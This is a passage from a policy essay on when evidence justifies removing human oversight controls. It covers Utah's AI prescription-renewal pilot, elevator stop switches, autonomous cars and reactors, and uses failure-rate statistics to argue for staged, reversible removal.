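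The pharmacist would then usually be the only professional to check a renewal before the patient takes the drug. Each renewal is labeled as coming from an AI, and a pharmacist with doubts can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. Pharmacists are well placed to catch a wrong dose or a dangerous combination. But the Office designed the pilots to change pharmacists' work as little as possible, so they get no extra time to interview the patient, and they will often have no recent test results. The state should not count them as a replacement for the doctor.

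Every renewal also carries a licensed doctor's name, but under the agreement the licensing division will not discipline a doctor merely for being named as the prescriber on the AI's renewals. Patients can still sue for malpractice, but doctors cannot correct cases they have not seen.

Utah's Office has since drafted a law under which these later checks would not count as meaningful review. The 24 November draft, which Nonalgorithmic describes, treats a review as meaningful only if a clinician evaluates the output for the individual patient before it reaches that patient, and can change or reject it. Checking only a sample does not count either, nor does reviewing with too little time or information. This is much clearer than Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which does not define "effectively".

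By that definition, phases two and three of the pilot have no meaningful review, and the draft would allow systems without it only under a temporary agreement with the state. Utah is still approving more of them. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three new pilots in October that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. The draft would also let patients sue whoever controls an AI that acts before a clinician's review, as they could sue a health care provider. A company facing that risk might keep paying doctors to check its riskiest renewals even after the state stops requiring it.

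## What evidence would justify removing a control

The override control is still in place in most of the eight cases so far, even where it seldom helps. The table below compares the cases. A rescue is any use of the control that prevented harm or corrected a clear error.

| Case | Control | Time to act | Known rescues | Known wrong activations | What replaced the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
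| Boeing 737 MAX | Trim and cutout switches, trim wheel (stop and takeover) | Seconds to minutes | One, Lion Air 043 | None clear | Nothing, but new software reduced the need |
| Reactors | Manual trip (stop) | 30 seconds was enough at Salem, at low power | Two at Salem, one probably by coincidence | None for the trip, but operators cut back the cooling at Three Mile Island | Nothing, though some new plants must be safe without it |
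| Insulin pumps | Manual corrections (takeover) | Usually hours | Not counted | Not counted | The iLet's algorithm, with injections in reserve |
| Driverless cars | Steering wheel and brake pedal (takeover) | A few seconds | Not counted | Not counted | The ADS, remote staff and fleet suspensions |
| Trading and AI models | Kill switch (stop) | Seconds to minutes in trading | Citigroup's trader, after $1.4 billion of sales | Possibly the June 2026 shutdown of two AI models | Nothing, but automatic limits act first |
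| Hiring tools under the EU AI Act | Recruiter's approval (review) | Until invitations go out | None yet, as the duties start in December 2027 | None yet | Nothing |
| Officials and judges | Power to change a decision (review) | Often about five minutes | Allegheny staff declined to investigate 43% of wrongly marked cases | Most bail judges did worse than the algorithm | Nothing, and Poland dropped the algorithm instead |
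| Utah prescriptions | Doctor's approval (review) | Before the pharmacy gets the renewal | Two doctors rejected about 3% of the AI's recommendations | Up to 6%, where a second doctor disagreed with the first | Planned: monthly samples and the pharmacist |

Only the last two rows contain anything like a rate. The others are based on a few well-known events, and an entry of "not counted" doesn't mean zero. A company that wanted to remove one of these controls would mostly have to start measuring from scratch. None of the eight cases has a long record of operation after a removal, but a much older machine does.

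### The elevator stop switch

Passenger elevators once had a stop switch that anyone in the car could use. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* describes designs that engineers at the elevator company Otis tried to patent in 1925. The operator's panel had eight controls, while the passengers' version kept only the floor buttons, a direction switch and a safety switch.

The stop switch also reassured people. Henn reports in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* that the first passengers to find an elevator without an operator often walked straight back out. Building owners pressed for automatic elevators after New York's operators went on strike in 1945. Manufacturers then ran advertisements showing children and grandmothers riding alone, and installed a recorded voice that directed nervous passengers to a big red stop button.

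The main US elevator code, published by the engineering society ASME, now bans that button in passenger elevators. The 2004 edition requires a stop switch that is key-operated or behind a locked cover (ASME 2004). Freight elevators must still have a stop switch that works without a key. Mechanics also have stop switches on top of the car and in the pit below it, and the code provides for a firefighter's stop switch in some elevators.

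Florida Administrative Code's *Emergency Stop Switches and In-Car Stop Switches*, current to December 2024, allows an open emergency stop switch in an enclosed passenger elevator car only if the car dates from before 14 May 1979. Owners of those cars can remove the switch with the state's written approval. Cars with perforated walls must keep it, because a passenger's fingers could reach into the shaft while the car is moving.

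California's safety board proposed a similar change in 1999. According to *Cal-OSHA*, an article in the California Regulatory Law Reporter, the board believed the switch dated from a time when elevator cars were not fully enclosed. If a passenger's arm or coat caught between the car and the shaft, someone had to stop the car at once. Solid walls and other safety features had removed that need, but passengers still pressed the switch by accident or as a prank. The elevator industry believed this misuse had caused more accidents than the switch had prevented.

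That belief may well be right, but the article gives no figures for it. At the same hearing, the board considered requiring owners to fit escalators with brushes or plates to keep shoes and fingers out of the gap beside the steps. It decided to look at injury statistics and costs before voting. The article doesn't mention the board deciding to do the same for the stop switch.

A search did not find the code committee's own reasons. *Elevator World*'s *The A17.1 Centennial* says the code's handbook explains the reasons for changes, so they may be there. Florida's cut-off date suggests that the ban may have come with the 1978 edition, and the magazine published a summary of that edition's changes that December.

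California's final rule, the Department of Industrial Relations' *Operating Devices and Control Equipment*, allows a locked switch only if the car has solid walls from floor to top. The car must also not move with its doors open, except for small corrections to keep it level with the floor. When an owner replaces an open switch, the state must inspect the new one before the elevator carries passengers.

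The case for the change therefore rested mainly on engineering. The walls and door locks protect against the hazard the switch was for, and anyone can check that they are there. That is stronger evidence than a low accident count, which might be luck. Passengers could also still call for help. By about 1970 the code required an alarm bell in cars without an operator and, in taller buildings, a means of two-way conversation.

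The same argument doesn't apply to the public stop buttons on escalators, because passengers stand on the moving parts, can often hear or see that something is wrong, and are usually safer once the steps stop. In 2019, a loose bolt let a guide track drop inside an escalator in a shopping mall in Victoria, Canada, and the track caught several steps. A shopper heard the noise and pressed the button, according to Technical Safety BC's *Escalator noise prompts shopper to hit emergency stop button on mall escalator* (2019).

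### The rule of three

Most systems in the table have no equivalent of a solid wall, so the argument for removal depends on how often they fail. A record without failures is encouraging, but it proves little if it is short. By the rule of three, after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence.

Suppose that each trial has the same chance r of failing and that the trials are independent. The chance that one trial succeeds is 1 − r, so the chance that all n succeed is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time:

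(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When r is small, ln(1 − r) is very close to −r, so r ≈ 3/n. This approximation is too rough for a handful of trials. For NuScale's six control-room tests, it gives 50 percent, while the exact equation gives 39 percent.

In Utah, doctors must review 250 renewals in each group of medicines before they stop checking in advance. If none of the 250 contained a dangerous error, the rate of such errors could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2 percent. The true rate is probably lower, but at 1.2 percent a service that handled 10,000 renewals a month would issue about 120 dangerous ones. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 renewals without a dangerous error.

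The rule also covers only errors that someone would have noticed. If the reviewing doctors miss half of the dangerous renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.4 percent even when they find none in 250.

Road deaths are so rare that it takes a great many miles to compare death rates. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a rate typical of US roads, an automated fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was lower. Waymo's 270 million driverless miles come close. But the calculation applies only if nobody died in any crash involving its cars, including crashes that other drivers caused, because the human rate includes those too.

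### After a death or a software update

After a single death, the fleet must drive more miles before the data can show that it is safer than human drivers. The death does not show that the fleet is worse, because human drivers would have caused about three over the same distance. The figures below use the same confidence level and human rate.

| Deaths in the fleet's record | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
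|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 5 | 964 million |

How long the test takes depends heavily on how much safer the cars are. A fleet with 80 percent fewer deaths than human drivers would expect one death in about 460 million miles, and that record would be enough to show that it was safer. A fleet with 20 percent fewer deaths would need roughly 6.4 billion miles, with about 56 deaths along the way. A regulator who insisted on statistical proof before allowing such cars could delay a real improvement for years, but without that proof the regulator might approve cars that were slightly worse than human drivers.

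The company also has to fix the length of the test in advance. Suppose it plans to stop at 275 million miles if nobody has died, but to continue to 435 million if one person has. A fleet that is only as safe as human drivers would have a 5 percent chance of passing either check alone, but about a 7.6 percent chance of passing at least one of them. Every further extension raises that chance. Statisticians can design tests that allow for repeated checks, but the company has to choose one before it sees the results.

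Software updates cause a different problem, because miles driven on an earlier version are evidence about that version. If a fleet drives 20 million miles a month and gets new driving software every three months, no version drives more than 60 million miles. Even if there are no deaths in those miles, they show only that the death rate is below 5 per 100 million miles, a limit more than four times the human rate.

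It is reasonable to test each new software version on recorded situations from earlier driving, especially the difficult ones, and to count some of the old miles towards its safety record if its behaviour has hardly changed. Restarting the count after every update would be too strict, since most updates change little and some fix known faults, but updates can't be ignored, because one bad line of code can affect every car overnight. Developers can also count injury crashes, which happen far more often than deaths and so provide enough data sooner. This works only if deaths fall about as much as injuries do, and they may not, since a fleet could eliminate minor collisions in car parks and still occasionally fail to detect a pedestrian at speed.

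The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent and that future conditions will resemble those of the test. A million miles without an incident in Phoenix provide little evidence about safety on an icy road in Buffalo. Because San Francisco's power cut disabled the traffic lights at thousands of junctions at once, Waymo's difficulties that day were closer to one large failure than to thousands of small, independent ones.

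### What a record with the control in place leaves out

Years of operation without harm don't show that a system no longer needs a human reviewer, because that record measures how the system and the reviewer perform together. If a reviewer catches 90 percent of a system's errors, 250 cases without harm are compatible with an error rate of about 12 percent for the system alone. Removing the reviewer could then cause ten times as much harm as before.

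Counting the reviewer's corrections would solve part of this, but people often fail to record them, as happened on Lion Air 043. People can also step in before the system has a chance to fail. A pilot who expects rough weather may switch off the autopilot early, and a clerk may handle an unusual case by hand without running it through the software. The system then has an excellent record partly because people have kept the hard cases away from it.

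The joint record can also understate how well a system would perform alone, because some interventions do more harm than good, as most of the bail judges' did. An investigator therefore has to work out what would have happened without the person. Robotaxi companies can do this fairly well by replaying a takeover in simulation with the human input removed, but there is no comparable way to find out what a detained defendant would have done if released.

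Removing a control may also change how people behave. Manufacturers may design more carefully when nobody can correct the machine, as the NRC hopes they will for plants that need no human action in an accident. Or they may lose a source of warnings, because the people who used the control also reported strange behaviour. Nobody can tell from records made before the removal which will happen.

### Tests that would support a removal

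The most direct way to test whether people can still use a control is to plant errors for them to catch. An employer could add 50 bad recommendations to the thousands its hiring tool makes and count how many the recruiters reject. If they rejected ten, their true detection rate would probably be between 11 and 33 percent. Someone must withdraw any planted error that the recruiters miss before it affects a real applicant. Some airports already test security screeners this way, using X-ray machines that occasionally show a fictitious weapon.

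Drills like these must be unannounced and more realistic than Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS, which left out the false warnings. Pilots and reactor operators should practise in simulators, where a confusing fault cannot kill anyone, without knowing which session will contain the fault. Regular planted errors may also keep reviewers more alert, because people detect frequent signals better than rare ones. If so, detection will fall again when the drills stop, so an employer who wants to rely on the measured detection rate has to keep running them.

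A failed drill shows that the chance of a successful intervention, p in the value formula, is low. That alone doesn't justify removing the control, because the system may still fail often enough to need a better safeguard.

Audits of past overrides provide the other half of the evidence, as long as experts also do a blind review of a sample of the decisions that nobody overruled. Auditors should also look for overrides that prevented harm but that nobody reported as having done so, for example by comparing maintenance logs with flight recordings.

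For controls that people use often, such as an insulin pump's correction button, an organisation can run a trial with and without the control. Waymo could have kept its confirmation requests in a random half of its cars after the power cut, with a limit on how long a car would wait. Random assignment matters because people who choose to give up a control probably differ from those who keep it.

Trials that remove a control from one group and keep it in another are nearly useless for rare emergencies. A trial needs about 23,500 cases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that removal doubles a failure rate of one in 1,000, and more than two million in each group if the rate is one in 100,000. Some trials would also be too dangerous to run, such as one that disconnected the shutdown button in half of the country's reactors. A safer design records the person's decisions without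 putting them into effect, so that researchers can later compare them with the automated system's. This works for prescriptions and loans, but not for steering, where each action changes what happens next.

Engineers also need to search for failures that would disable the system and its backup together. They can list everything both depend on, including power, sensors, software, networks and maintenance crews, and remove each item in turn. Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 days and its backup fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both fail together about once in a million days. If 5 percent of the system's failures also disable the backup, they fail together about six times as often.

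This search should cover both the old control and its replacement. Removing a passenger's stop button loses less if the button works only through the car's main computer. But a remote stop that uses the same phone network as the car's other communications might be no better.

Even with this evidence, the removal should happen in stages. Before the first stage starts, the company and the regulator would choose which results allow the next stage and which bring the control back. The FDA did this for the sedation machine SEDASYS, but Utah's original agreement did not. The first stage should cover cases in which a mistake does little damage and someone can correct it, such as prescription renewals for a heartburn tablet.

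Removing a control can be hard to reverse even if the company leaves the hardware in place, because staff who stopped reviewing two years ago may be too out of practice to resume immediately. To keep the removal reversible, the company has to pay for staff to keep practicing until the last stage is over, which makes the early stages less profitable than the company might hope.

### Reasons to keep a control that nobody uses

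All of these tests cover only failures that somebody has thought of. A control may be most valuable in failures that nobody anticipated, especially a stop control, which an operator can use without diagnosing the problem. The NRC keeps its uncredited shutdown button for roughly this reason.

The possibility of an unforeseen failure is a good argument for cheap, simple controls. Suppose such a failure has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, would do a billion dollars of damage, and leaves a person a 20 percent chance of stopping it. The control is then worth about $20,000 a year, which easily pays for a switch and an annual test but not for someone to sit beside the switch day and night.

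The possibility of unforeseen failures is a much weaker argument for keeping takeover controls and review power. People find these failures the hardest to diagnose, as the crews of Lion Air 610 and Three Mile Island did. The argument also has no natural limit, because nobody can prove that no unknown failure remains. Applied strictly, it would have kept the open stop switch in every elevator. A control can also have unforeseen effects, such as a passenger stopping a robotaxi on a railway crossing.

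The hardware for a control usually costs little, which supporters often cite as a reason to keep it, but staff, training and mistaken activations may be expensive. A control can also do harm by making a weaker design look acceptable, as in the 737 MAX. Regulators can avoid this harm by keeping the control but giving it no credit in the safety assessment.

The last reason is legitimacy. People may accept a powerful machine only if somebody can stop it, and some would want that power even if statistics showed that using it made them less safe. The history of elevators suggests that public confidence matters in practice. Henn dates the automatic elevator to about 1900 and reports that people took more than 50 years to become comfortable with it.

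If a control no longer works, people's confidence in it is misplaced, and they may take risks they would otherwise avoid. An honest alternative is to give them something that does work, such as an elevator's alarm bell or a right to appeal to a person who has time to read the file. A person has the strongest claim to a stop button when they bear most of the risk of using it. A passenger alone in a slow shuttle on a private road has a good claim to one, but the claim is weaker on a freeway, where stopping could also endanger the people in the cars behind.

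### Repairing or moving the control

Removal is seldom the only choice, and often not the best one. What to do depends on why the control stopped being useful.

| Why the control no longer helps | Likely remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard has gone | Remove it | A gear display in a car with no driver |
| The link to the machine is broken or shared | Repair it, or add a separate route | The second coil in Salem's breakers |
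| People have too little time | Let software act first and a person decide on the restart | Limits on a trading program |
| People lack information or practice | Provide them, or move the control to someone who has them | A firefighter's controller for a robotaxi |
| People do more harm than good with it | Restrict its use | The locked elevator switch |

Elevator codes kept the stop switch but moved it behind a lock. Mechanics and inspectors have the keys, know what the switch does and need it for their work. Passengers had few reasons left to use it but could still cause trouble with it. Restricting a control to the people who still need it gives up less protection than removing it for everyone.

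But moving a control usually adds delay. A locked switch can't help a passenger whose coat is caught in the door, so the change depends on the doors and walls working. Similarly, moving a robotaxi's brake from the passenger to a remote operator makes sense only if the car can handle the first few seconds itself.

Repairing a control is better than removing it when oversight is still needed and people could provide it with reasonable support. For example, recruiters who have 50 seconds for each application may do much better with five minutes. If the employer finds that too expensive, it can improve the tool, use it for fewer decisions or stop using it. Removing only the recruiter would save money but wouldn't address the tool's errors.

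### Who should have to prove what

A company that wants to remove a control should normally have to show that the system will be at least as safe without it. The company expects to gain from the removal, holds most of the data and can pay for the tests, while passengers or patients bear much of the risk. EASA's researchers applied this standard to flights with one pilot at the controls.

The same standard should apply to anyone who relies on a control. An employer who defends a poor hiring tool by saying that recruiters check its results is also making a safety claim, and should have to show that the recruiters catch the tool's errors. Regulators have generally asked for much less evidence that people catch errors, as the FAA's four-second guidance for pilots shows.

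Failures are often too rare for either side to prove its case, so the regulator needs a default. If the control is cheap and mistaken use does little harm, it should stay, but the safety assessment should not count it as a safeguard. If there is good evidence that the control itself does harm, as with the bail judges' overrides, its supporters should have to justify keeping it unchanged. Instead of handing the decision to the algorithm, a court could first require a written reason for each override and later check whether the reasons were good.

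The amount of proof should also depend on what could go wrong. An engineering argument is enough to remove a gear display that nobody will read. Before removing a doctor's review of blood thinners, the state should ask for data on patient outcomes from an evaluator the company does not pay. Where one failure could kill hundreds of people and no test could be large enough, the best evidence is a design in which the dangerous failure cannot happen, or a separate safeguard that works without human action.

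Regulators also bear some of the burden of proof, since they wrote the requirement. They could set a review date for each required control and make operators report drills, rescues and mistaken activations until then. Without such a date, a rule can outlast its purpose. California still required the open stop switch more than 20 years after Florida's cut-off date, and throughout that time a passenger could stop an elevator between floors by bumping into the panel.
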